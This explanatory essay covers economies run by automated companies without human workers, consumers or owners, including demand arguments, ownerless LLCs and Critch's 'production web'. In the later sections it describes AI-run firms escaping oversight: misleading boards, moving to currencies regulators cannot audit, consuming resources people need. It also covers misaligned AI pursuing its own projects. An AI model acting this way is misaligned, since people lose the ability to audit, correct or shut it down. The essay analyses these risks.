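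The example leaves out energy, although steelmaking needs a lot of it. Binder finds that the world has too little oil to build much more than twice today's stock of machines and buildings with current methods. Switching entirely to solar power with batteries would lengthen the shortest doubling time from about 10 months to about 18. Solar panels also limit growth directly, because they must first generate the energy used to make them. Binder argues in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that light panels designed to last only a year could generate the energy used to make them, their storage and their power lines in about ten days. Other industries have less room to improve. The best iron and aluminium producers already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

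Land is the next limit. The same part of the series estimates that covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the 18 the world uses now. If demand grew 35% a year, it would reach that level in about 19 years. The panels and power lines would need more than five times the world's copper reserves, although aluminium could replace much of the copper. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the laws of thermodynamics will limit it before data or capital does.

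These limits would certainly end the growth, at least on Earth, and Alexander's companies would have to mine new worlds to keep growing. The loop could continue at zero growth, with the two firms replacing only what they use up. They might do this indefinitely with sunlight and scrap if they lost very little metal. Without recycling, they would stop when the ore ran out.

*Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) applies the mathematics to the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, in which chemical reactions use one another's products. The bacterium grows and divides without selling anything, but it faces a similar limit because it takes its food from outside and stops growing when the food runs out.

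### Repair, invention and theft

In the example, every robot wears out within a year. Von Neumann's full model can handle longer-lasting machines by treating a new robot, a one-year-old robot and so on as different goods. Longer-lasting robots would change the growth rate but not the logic. A bigger danger to the loop is needing a part that nobody in it makes. If the robots need a chip from a factory outside the loop and the factory closes, the mines stop once the existing robots wear out. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chip production could well be the bottleneck, since it is very complex and takes a long time to expand. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment for this to slow growth much, but conceded that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger category.

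The recipes in the model also never change. Invention would mostly help, and even choosing better among known methods shortens the doubling time. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets each industry use the cheapest recipe from any American table since 1947 and includes other savings, such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, which together cut doubling times to between four and eight months. A loop can run without inventing anything, but it cannot adapt when its ore gets worse.

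Theft slows the loop just as consumption does, and destroys it if thieves take more than 26% of output. Guards, courts and taxes come out of the same 26%. A broken promise could destroy the loop sooner. If the steel firm takes its 730 robots and never delivers the steel, the robot firm cannot build anything that year. Enforcers are the only role missing from Alexander's battery story, although he later suggests that automated companies might agree on a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth.

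### A reason to start

Alexander thought nobody would pay for a closed loop, but people might pay for one they expect to open later. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) suggests that the first autonomous robots may specialise in building more robots, because that would be so valuable. The owners would put off consuming so that they could consume far more later. For some years, their factories would look much like the steel and robot loop.

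They might then find it hard to stop. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. When a reader of his series asked who would buy a car every other day, another commenter answered that whoever controlled the machines might be in an arms race or want to remake the world to suit an ideology. These are motives for people and governments, so they explain a loop that somebody owns and directs.

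With nobody left to direct it, the loop can only follow its existing instructions. The robot firm's software buys steel below a certain price because someone once wrote that rule and nobody has changed it. Such rules could keep two simple companies trading for a long time, but the companies would be poorly equipped to notice and respond to a shortage of ore. Companies intelligent enough to cope might also reconsider what they were producing. Alexander did not expect any of this to happen. He thought a superintelligence would probably transform the world straight from the laboratory, before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

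## Who buys the output when no person does

The steel and robot firms always have customers, because each needs what the other makes. Most real companies, however, sell to people, or to other companies that do, and most people pay out of their wages. The most common objection to an economy without people is that it would destroy its own market, because once machines did all the work, nobody could afford what they made.

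### Companies that lay off their customers

The 2026 essay *The Dead Economy Theory* describes the effect of automation on spending in three steps. First, a company replaces much of its staff with AI, so its costs fall and its share price rises. Next, the dismissed workers spend less, the businesses that served them lose sales, and some of those businesses automate too. Finally, the first company's own sales stall because its customers were other companies' workers.

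According to the essay, a company would keep replacing workers even if it saw this coming. The essay cites "The AI Layoff Trap", a paper by the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, to explain why. A company that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose 20 equal companies share a market. Replacing one worker saves his employer $40,000 a year but costs the industry $50,000 in profit, because he stops buying its products. His employer bears only $2,500 of that loss, so it gains $37,500 overall. If all 20 companies replace one worker each, every company saves $40,000 and loses $50,000. They would be better off if none had automated, but no company gains by holding back alone. Better AI makes this problem worse, because it raises the saving from each layoff.

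Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole American economy. The investment research firm wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies lay off office workers, spend the savings on AI, and then find they can lay off more. The top 10% of earners do more than half of all consumer spending, so losing a fairly small number of good jobs hurts sales badly. Machines, Citrini notes, spend nothing on discretionary goods. The firm calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households.

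Investors took this seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that that week's dip in share prices might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

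*The Autofac Era*, a post on the forum LessWrong named after a Philip K. Dick story, makes the objection in a different way. Its author expects AI tools to do almost all mental and physical work within about five years. But these tools wouldn't want anything, even to stay switched on, so all demand would have to come from people. States would have to keep people buying by paying everyone a universal basic income, funded by public investment in companies. Otherwise, the author writes, "the entire economic system collapses", along with the money to run the AI.

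A reader asked why this was more plausible than Alexander's ascended economy. The author replied that parts of an economy that came to serve only themselves have historically collapsed, and that people have called them bubbles. The author was less sure what would happen if the entire economy became one bubble, and said it might sustain itself.

### Where the saved wages go

When a company stops paying a worker, the money it saves becomes profits, lower prices, investment or taxes. The economist Guy Berger made this point against the Citrini scenario, as Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* reports.

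In one of Citrini's own examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its workers lose $30 million a year. AI suppliers gain half of that, and the other half goes to the company's owners, or to its customers through lower prices. Total spending falls only if the recipients spend less of this money than the workers did. Similarly, the industry in the layoff example loses the full $50,000 only if none of the saved wages come back to it as sales.

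National accountants divide spending on a country's output into four parts:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + (exports − imports)

Worldwide, exports and imports cancel out. If consumption and government purchases both fell to zero, companies could in principle buy all the output as investment, selling machines and buildings to one another.

The equation does not show that they would. Statisticians count unsold goods as investment in inventories. If a carmaker builds 100 cars and sells 80, the other 20 count as investment and the equation balances, even if the carmaker is about to shut a factory. A convincing reply would have to show that companies would choose to buy machines, and that the machines would stay useful as their number grew.

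The simplest model with such machines is output = A × capital. Suppose A is 0.3, so 1,000 machines make 300 units of goods a year, and 5% of the machines wear out annually. People can consume each unit or turn it into another machine. If they consume 60% of output, or 180 units, they have 120 left to invest. Fifty of those replace worn-out machines and 70 add to the total, so the economy grows by 7%. If nobody consumes anything, 250 of the 300 units add to the total, and the economy grows by 25%. In general, growth equals A times the share of output invested, minus the rate of wear.

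| Share of output consumed | Growth with 5% wear | Growth with 20% wear |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0% | −15% |
| 60% | 7% | −8% |
| 0% | 25% | 10% |

The last column matters because computer equipment ages much faster than buildings. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) lists the rate of wear among the issues that are easy to lose track of in this debate. At 20% wear, an economy that consumed 60% of its output would shrink, even though its machines would be just as productive.

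Today's economies do not work like this model, because extra machines are worth less when there are too few workers to use them. Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a third hammer adds little while people have only two hands. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. In the model's terms, A has fallen whenever machines have multiplied faster than workers and technology could keep up. If robots could do everything workers do, this limit would disappear, and accumulating capital could sustain growth by itself.

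The objection therefore does not rule out an economy without human buyers. An economy needs spending, but the money does not have to come from wages or be spent on consumption.

### How a slump could come first

An economy could still fall into a slump during the transition. The model assumes that whatever people do not consume gets invested, but in practice nothing guarantees that this happens quickly.

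Consumption was 68% of American GDP in 2018 and investment was 18%, according to figures compiled by the economist Anton Korinek. If consumption suddenly fell by a tenth, investment would have to rise by nearly 40% to fill the gap. Companies could not plan and build that many power stations and data centres within a few months. In a scenario by Citrini Research, large technology companies spend up to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, but the economy still falls into recession. Some of the benefit also goes abroad, and in the scenario Taiwan and South Korea prosper while American consumers cut back.

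The danger therefore depends on how fast wages fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation, which takes over workers' tasks, and the accumulation of capital, which makes the remaining work more valuable. If there are enough complex tasks that machines cannot yet do, wages may rise forever, and people can keep buying the output. But Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* includes a simulation in which wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, and then plummet. The objection is most worrying on a path like this, because households and companies would have spent years planning for higher wages.

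Investment also depends on expected sales. A carmaker with idle assembly lines has little reason to buy another, however cheap it is. If enough companies expect a bad year, they cancel orders with one another and cause one. An economy that ran entirely on investment might be especially prone to this, because a company can usually put off buying a machine, whereas families keep buying food in a recession.

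Citrini argues that companies would keep spending on AI because it cuts costs. That could plausibly sustain AI suppliers' sales, but in the $100 million example the company's total spending still falls from $105 million to $90 million. A government could make up the difference by buying more or by taxing profits and paying the money to households. In the scenario, politicians argue over such plans while tax revenue from wages shrinks. A slump like this could ruin many companies and last for years, but it would not show that the economy needed wage earners in the long run, since the factories would still be there if orders recovered.

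A similar distinction limits the bubble argument. A speculator who buys an overpriced share makes money only if someone later pays more for it, whereas a robot that makes steel keeps making steel even if its resale price collapses. Some investment does depend on resale at a higher price. Doug Belshaw, in *Dead Economy Theory*, quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who thinks the real danger is that markets will keep moving money from productive work into "memestocks, vibes, and bubbles".

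Even productive investment can disappoint its owners. If people put off consuming to own more robots, and the robots only ever make more robots, their wealth never buys them anything to consume. The Autofac post has a point about these investors, but whether the loop would collapse depends on whether they lose patience and whether all owners want to consume eventually.

### Owners, shopping agents and machines

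If wages disappeared but people still owned the machines, the owners would be the remaining customers. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to capital after full automation. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient for American income before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They suggest that the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. People that rich would still buy things, and they imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach.

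However, the owners would not all save at the same rate, and those who saved the most would own a growing share of the machines. Suppose two families start with 1,000 machines each in the economy where A is 0.3 and wear is 5%. One consumes 60% of its output, so its stock of machines grows by 7% a year. The other consumes only 10%, and its stock grows by 22% a year. After 30 years the second family owns 98% of the machines, and the two together consume 11% of their output, down from 35%, although neither has changed its habits. Taxes, wars or a spendthrift heir could interrupt this, but Trammell and Patel think that AI might make such interruptions rarer by giving the rich more lasting control over their wealth.

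People might also remain customers in name while software does their shopping. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider agents that buy on behalf of humans but understand their wishes imperfectly. If the agents make independent mistakes and each household is a small part of the market, the mistakes largely cancel out. But if most households use agents with the same bias, or if a seller manipulates the agents, prices stop reflecting what people want.

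Suppose every shopping agent in a city buys too much rye bread. The bakeries bake more, the mills grind more rye, and families throw the extra loaves away. The accounts still record those loaves as household consumption, although nobody wanted them.

Korinek goes further and treats the machines themselves as buyers. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, describes humans and machines alike as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply work in return. As he puts it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, humans consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same". Conventional economics calls a person's share consumption and a machine's share investment or a business expense. In Korinek's model both are absorption, written X, with h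 for humans and m for machines:

Xₕ + Xₘ = F(Lₕ, Lₘ, T)

Output equals the total that humans and machines absorb. It depends on their combined labour, L, and on T, a resource in fixed supply such as land or energy. How fast each population grows depends on how much each of its members absorbs. The equation can still hold if human absorption, Xₕ, is zero. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, rejects as a fallacy the idea that humans are needed to provide demand.

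Korinek's model does not require machines to want anything, which answers a possible objection from the Autofac post. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) notes that absorbing resources does not require consciousness, and gives computer viruses as an example of how machines might take resources outside the market. The Autofac post similarly concedes that the assumption that only humans want things would fail if AI had motives of its own, or if a tool kept delivering goods after its users had gone.

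A simplified version of Korinek's example shows how such an economy could reach a steady state. Suppose that, with the available land, N machines can produce 10 × √N units a year, each machine needs one unit a year for upkeep, and human labour no longer adds to output.

| Machines | Output | Upkeep | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

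If people own the land and the machines, they do best with 25 machines, because a 26th would add slightly less output than its upkeep uses. If the machines keep everything they make and use it to multiply, their number rises to 100, where upkeep takes all the output. Growth then stops, unlike in the A × capital model, because land is fixed, and it resumes only if the machines become more productive. The technology is the same in both cases, and only control of the surplus differs.

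Korinek shows that if machines keep improving, the human population and the value of its labour shrink towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People keep all the property, and machines own nothing.
- Machines have no use for the fixed resources that go into human goods.
- Machines need something that only human labour can help produce.

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, in *When AIs become consumers*, in effect relies on the second condition. He imagines companies replacing nine billion human customers with trillions of AI agents that trade digital goods for digital money. He calls this a good thing and compares it to owners releasing an enslaved population. His agents are supposed to leave the physical world to people, but they would run on computers that need electricity and land, and trillions of them would probably compete with people for both.

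### A mutation that spreads

Even if people owned everything, they might not keep the economy at 25 machines. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a market in which people own the firms and the electricity supply, while software decides how to divide each machine's output between new machines and consumer goods. New machines run the same software as the machines that built them.

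In the 25-machine economy, each machine makes two units a year, one to replace itself and one for people. Suppose a small error leads one machine to put 1.02 units into new machines and 0.98 into consumer goods. Its descendants multiply by 2% a year while the others only replace themselves. If buyers could read the software perfectly, they would pay less for the faulty machines and run them less, so the fault would die out. Ely and Szentes prove that this safeguard fails if buyers' information is even slightly imperfect. Smaller errors are harder to detect, and as the error shrinks, the price penalty falls much faster than the advantage in reproduction. In the only stable outcome of their model, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

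Hadfield and Koh cite this as a stark failure of the theorem that competitive markets are efficient. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), commenting on an earlier draft, suggested that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing, and that people could write more elaborate contracts with them. Owners would also see their consumption shrink for years before it reached zero, and they could scrap the whole stock and start again from a clean copy of the software, although the same kind of error might return. The result is best read as a warning that owning the machines does not guarantee control over what they make.

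### GDP without consumers

Korinek divides American GDP in 2018 by whether humans or machines absorb it. Humans absorbed $13.9 trillion through consumption, machines absorbed $3.6 trillion through investment, and the two shared $3.5 trillion of government spending. These add up to slightly more than the GDP of $20.4 trillion because the country imported more than it exported. The division is rough because official investment figures include new houses, which people live in. Korinek warns that the division badly understates the machines' share, because most of what machines absorb counts as a business expense.

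A robot's electricity is a business expense, like a bakery's flour, so it does not add to GDP separately. If statisticians treated robots as households, the same electricity would count as consumption, and GDP would rise even though the economy produced nothing extra.

Real growth also depends on whose purchases statisticians use to adjust for price changes. Korinek argues that the goods machines buy have been getting cheaper faster than the goods people buy, because people's purchases involve more human labour. Measured by what machines buy, the economy has therefore been growing faster than people have noticed.

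If nobody consumed and governments bought nothing, the world's GDP would consist entirely of investment. In the A × capital example, GDP would be 300 units in the first year, of which 50 would replace worn-out machines and 250 would enlarge the stock. In the economy with fixed land, GDP is 50 with 25 machines, and people consume half of it. With 100 machines, GDP doubles to 100, but upkeep uses all of it, so people consume nothing and output net of wear is zero.

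## How competition could remove people from firms

The steel and robot firms show that a machine-only economy could run, but not how today's companies, which depend on people in every role, could come to operate without them. Several writers think ordinary competition might be enough to cause this. If a company keeps people in jobs that machines do better, it loses business to companies that use machines. This could continue until people hold none of those jobs, even if nobody wants that result.

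### An economy with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the essay that Marszalski compares with *Accelerando*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes where this might end. He imagines uploaded minds that can rent abilities instead of having them. An upload stops doing arithmetic because it can buy time from a company called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. It hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to manage its assets and its personal life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and the others outcompete them. Eventually only modules remain, trading services with one another, and they need not resemble a person.

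Bostrom compares such structures to companies and states. People generally assume that a company has no experiences beyond those of the people in it, and they close one without remorse when it no longer benefits anybody. A society made entirely of such structures could be richer and cleverer than ours, yet "uninhabited". Bostrom returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he describes economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit" and calls the result "a Disneyland with no children". Scott Alexander quotes the passage in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

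The argument has two premises. The first is that minds like ours would not be the most productive kind. Bostrom suggests that they may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy a skill from one head to another. He concedes that a mathematics module might work only with a language module tailored to it, in which case minds with a human-like set of abilities could still be the most competitive. The second premise is that whatever replaced such minds would have no experiences. Bostrom gives less support for this and presents it as a possibility that nobody can rule out.

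Either premise could be true without the other. If the winners were conscious, they might enjoy their wealth, but they might also be miserable. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, conscious workers do nothing but drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". A more hopeful possibility is that future minds would still dance and write poetry, since people do these things partly to show off their abilities and future minds might need to show off too. Bostrom doubts they would, because an auditor could inspect such a mind directly instead of relying on displays.

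A company can choose between a person and a machine on economic grounds alone. Two programs that do the same work at the same cost are equally profitable, whether or not either feels anything.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how machines might displace people across an industry. In one case, firms employ both and gradually reduce the human share. In another, some firms employ only people and others use only machines. A small improvement in AI can then make the machine-only firms cheaper and drive all the human-only firms out of business at once, so workers may get little warning even if the technology improves steadily.

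Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could lose the competition. They could run out of resources and go extinct, or they could survive in undiminished numbers with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because agents that care only about growth would use up resources that could have gone to something worthwhile.

### The production web

Bostrom's modules differ greatly from any existing company. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario that starts much closer to the present in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which lists Alexander's "ascended economy" among its forerunners.

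Critch's story begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flow and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct staff and even settle some disputes without their help. Companies that use it heavily outperform their competitors, so the competitors adopt it too, and some companies replace their chief executives.

Next, the most automated companies begin to trade largely with one another. They supply materials, land, buildings and power to manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Critch calls this group the production web. It can operate without input from outside companies. One member develops software that writes software, including better versions of the management program. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers and given them generous severance packages.

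Then supervisors can no longer keep up with the companies. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow for their deals. Regulators then lack the transaction records they need for an audit. Board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it. Lawsuits fail because competition law mainly addresses harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of goods at very low prices.

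By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind. In the fastest version, decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) give away so many houses, cars and yachts that hardly anybody objects, and within about a year they are building 100,000 free houses a day. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce remains, no matter who gives in to it first. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one member wanders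 off, the others keep going, and that person usually rejoins them. He therefore argues that fixing or shutting down any one company might not be enough, and that governments and companies may also have to reduce the pressure itself.

The early stages of Critch's story require only ordinary business sense. The story is weaker where boards lose control, because Critch never explains what happens to the profits. His companies roughly maximise production, but shareholders want dividends. A company that produced more and more but never paid dividends would struggle to compete for investment with rivals that did. Its shareholders could also elect a new board to replace the software.

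Competition gives boards a reason to stop reviewing what their software does. Suppose building a warehouse takes ten contracts, one after another, and the board spends two days reviewing each. A rival that leaves the contracts to software completes all ten in ten minutes and starts building almost three weeks earlier. The slower board will probably give up reviewing individual contracts. But it can limit in advance what the software may spend or borrow, as companies already do with purchasing staff, and it can keep the power to switch the software off. These controls protect the owners only if the board understands the business well enough to choose them and gets honest reports.

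Managers may also lose control before they formally give it up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams succeed even though their output no longer reflects their human members' values, important work could gradually diverge from what people want even while a person still approves it.

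### What companies and governments need people for

Critch's companies become most dangerous once they no longer need to please anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this idea to the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence that nobody designed, because the systems cannot function without them. A company has to treat its workers well enough that they turn up. A government needs taxpayers, and soldiers and police who will follow orders, so it can't mistreat everybody at once. If machines take over this work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, even if they keep every legal right.

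People who lose their jobs can then lose influence in other ways. Striking achieves nothing if nobody needs their work. Without wages, they also buy less, so companies have less reason to care what they want. Companies that grow richer can spend more on shaping laws and public opinion. All of this could happen without an AI trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. In Critch's story, people experience relative disempowerment first and absolute disempowerment later.

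Rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources, offer a partial test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such governments have little incentive to look after their people, and that a government living on taxes from AI would be in the same position. It therefore recommends that legislators tax AI early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens. Its claim that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better evidence for relative disempowerment, since their governments provide for citizens fairly well but give them little say.

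Workers' share of income in the United States is falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). On a different measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

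Much of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income came before the current generation of AI. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between about 54% and 57% since 2010. People have not left firms either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hours worked were flat in the third quarter and have risen by about 0.4% a year since late 2019. The figures also do not measure who controls the income that workers no longer get, though at present most of it goes to companies with human owners. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, which would help to show who controls that income.

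Governments could respond by taxing automated companies or closing them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, considers the objection that such corporations would hasten human disempowerment. It replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere with or without these corporations, and that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute the gains, especially to those who lose their jobs.

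Kulveit and colleagues worry that relying on governments in this way only shifts the burden. If wages disappear and the state supports everyone, people will depend more on a state that needs them less. Critch imagines governments that cannot shut down the production web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. That may be plausible late in his story, but for years beforehand a government could refuse to register such companies or ask courts to dissolve them.

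*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Angry voters or a deep recession could well interrupt that progress. Advanced AI depends on large investments and on power stations and chip factories, which people would still largely run in the early stages.

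### Would human owners stay in charge?

The researcher Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could still own the companies even if nobody needed their work. If AIs earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, people can quickly build more computers to run more AIs, and the competition may push those wages down to what the AIs need to keep running. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50%. He sees no reason why competition would turn AIs into owners, because someone who wants to get rich can let AIs invest her money unsupervised and still own the proceeds.

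*Superintelligence 18*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, is similarly optimistic. It expects people with some capital to do well if nobody steals it or manoeuvres it away from them and their population does not grow too fast, and it does not consider these risks very large. Bostrom was less confident in his 2004 essay, where he warned that powerful agents without human values might take people's property by force, or more subtly by influencing governments to pass laws that favour those agents.

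Beren Millidge doubts that human ownership would last even if everyone obeyed the law. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he points out that landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. They were ideally placed to own the factories too, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players. Factories earned far more than farmland, and many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they needed little aristocratic money. Spreading investments across existing companies would not have been enough to preserve the aristocrats' position, because most of the growth came from new companies.

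Millidge calculates that if newcomers capture just 1% of the wealth in each "economic generation", the original owners will hold only half of it after 69 generations. He thinks newcomers probably capture more than half in practice. At 50%, the original owners would hold less than 1% after seven generations.

This leaves out any wealth that flows back. Suppose AIs gain 1% of people's wealth in each generation, and taxes return 2% of the AIs' wealth to people. People's share settles at two-thirds of all wealth. If the AIs gain 50% and taxes return 2%, people end up with about 4%. People keep half if the two percentages are equal, which depends on a government able and willing to collect the taxes.

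Another weakness of the comparison with aristocrats is that they lost to human beings who could own factories themselves. An AI could own a factory only as a legal person or, in effect, by controlling a company that no human owned. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build such independent agents. He thinks they are more likely to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from companies slowly giving their software more freedom. Even then, he expects most people to be much better off than they are now for decades or longer, while their share of the economy shrinks.

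People could also lose control of companies while still owning shares in them. Millidge notes that managers know far more about a business than its investors do, and that someone with money in many companies has little reason to study any one of them. Investors can usually prevent the worst abuses but little else. AI managers that were faster and better informed than any human would widen the gap between what managers and investors know.

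Most shareholders already know little about their companies but still receive dividends, partly because of courts, auditors and the threat of a new board. A practical test of owners' control is whether they could dismiss the software that runs their company. They would need accurate reports to notice that something was wrong, a replacement that behaved differently, and a court whose orders the company obeyed. Replacing the software would achieve little if every management program on the market had the same fault.

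Software that reliably followed its owners' wishes would report honestly and step aside when they asked. Davidson therefore finds gradual disempowerment convincing only if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the people in charge want, or if a small number of people end up with most of the power. He asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Having a human in charge might be little comfort to most people, because a company's one trillionaire owner may need nobody else as a worker or customer.

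Davidson would leave much of the work on this problem for later, because a gradual change gives people time to understand it and respond. But in Critch's story, people recognise the danger only when they already depend on the companies. Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing might be a grave mistake.

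He nevertheless makes the best case he can for the opposing view. In his scenario, about 20 leading companies sell AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. Customers gain an advantage over one another by letting the AI spend some of its time on its own projects, and they come to believe things that justify this, such as that they have no place judging an AI that wants to make paperclips. The process resembles the spread of the software fault in Ely and Szentes's market, but is more deliberate. Some investors object and try to hold on to their wealth, but they have to use the same misaligned AI to keep up. Their share of the economy keeps shrinking, partly because people who distrust the technology start fewer AI companies.

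## Companies without members or managers

If competition removes human owners from companies, it will probably take decades. Some lawyers think a founder could deliberately create a company without human owners under existing law. One way is to form a company whose only owner puts software in charge and then leaves. Another is to set up a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), in which programs on a blockchain hold the money and carry out decisions.

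In 1986, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that became ownerless by buying back all its own shares. An ordinary corporation would struggle to run this way. It normally needs human directors, and under Delaware law a corporation cannot vote shares it holds in itself, so nobody could elect the directors.

### A founder who walks away

The law professor Shawn Bayern found a more promising form in the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American type of company. Its members, or owners, run it under an operating agreement, a private contract that can arrange the company's affairs in almost any way they like. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed using such an agreement to put a program in control. He sets out the steps in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

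1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to doing whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program, and any machines it runs on, to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

Bayern's example is a network of vending machines. The program pays people in bitcoin, a digital currency that needs no bank, to install and refill the machines, after checking that they have done the work. The company owns the machines and is a party to the contracts. The program owns and owes nothing, but nobody inside the company can overrule it. A founder might give up her profits like this for the technical challenge, or because a business that needs no profit can charge less.

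Bayern expects little argument about the first three steps. The fourth depends on how state law treats an LLC after its last member leaves. Usually the company must eventually dissolve, meaning it stops ordinary business, sells its property, pays its debts and closes.

| Law | Default rule when the only member leaves | What the founder would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the model for more than 20 states | The company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members | Remove the 90-day limit |
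| New York | The company dissolves unless someone continues it within 180 days or another period set in the agreement | Set a very long period |
| Nevada | The member's departure neither ends her membership nor dissolves the company | Allow her to leave completely |

The uniform act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not among them. An official comment added in 2013 also describes the act's grounds for dissolution as defaults, apart from dissolution by a court or the state. Bayern concludes that an agreement could delete the limit, and the company could then last indefinitely without members.

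New York's law is less helpful to Bayern than it first appears. He quotes the words that let the agreement choose a different period, but under the rest of the provision, that period is for the last member's legal representative to agree to continue the company and to have a new member admitted. Even if an agreement set the period at a thousand years, a judge could well decide that the company still had to look for a new member and could not simply do without one. Nevada's rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects the business by still counting the departing member as a member, which is nearly the opposite of what Bayern needs.

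Bayern also describes a version in which each company always has a member. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, with the same kind of operating agreement. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, as the law requires, and neither member is human. The companies in Manfred Macx's network in *Accelerando* own one another in much the same way.

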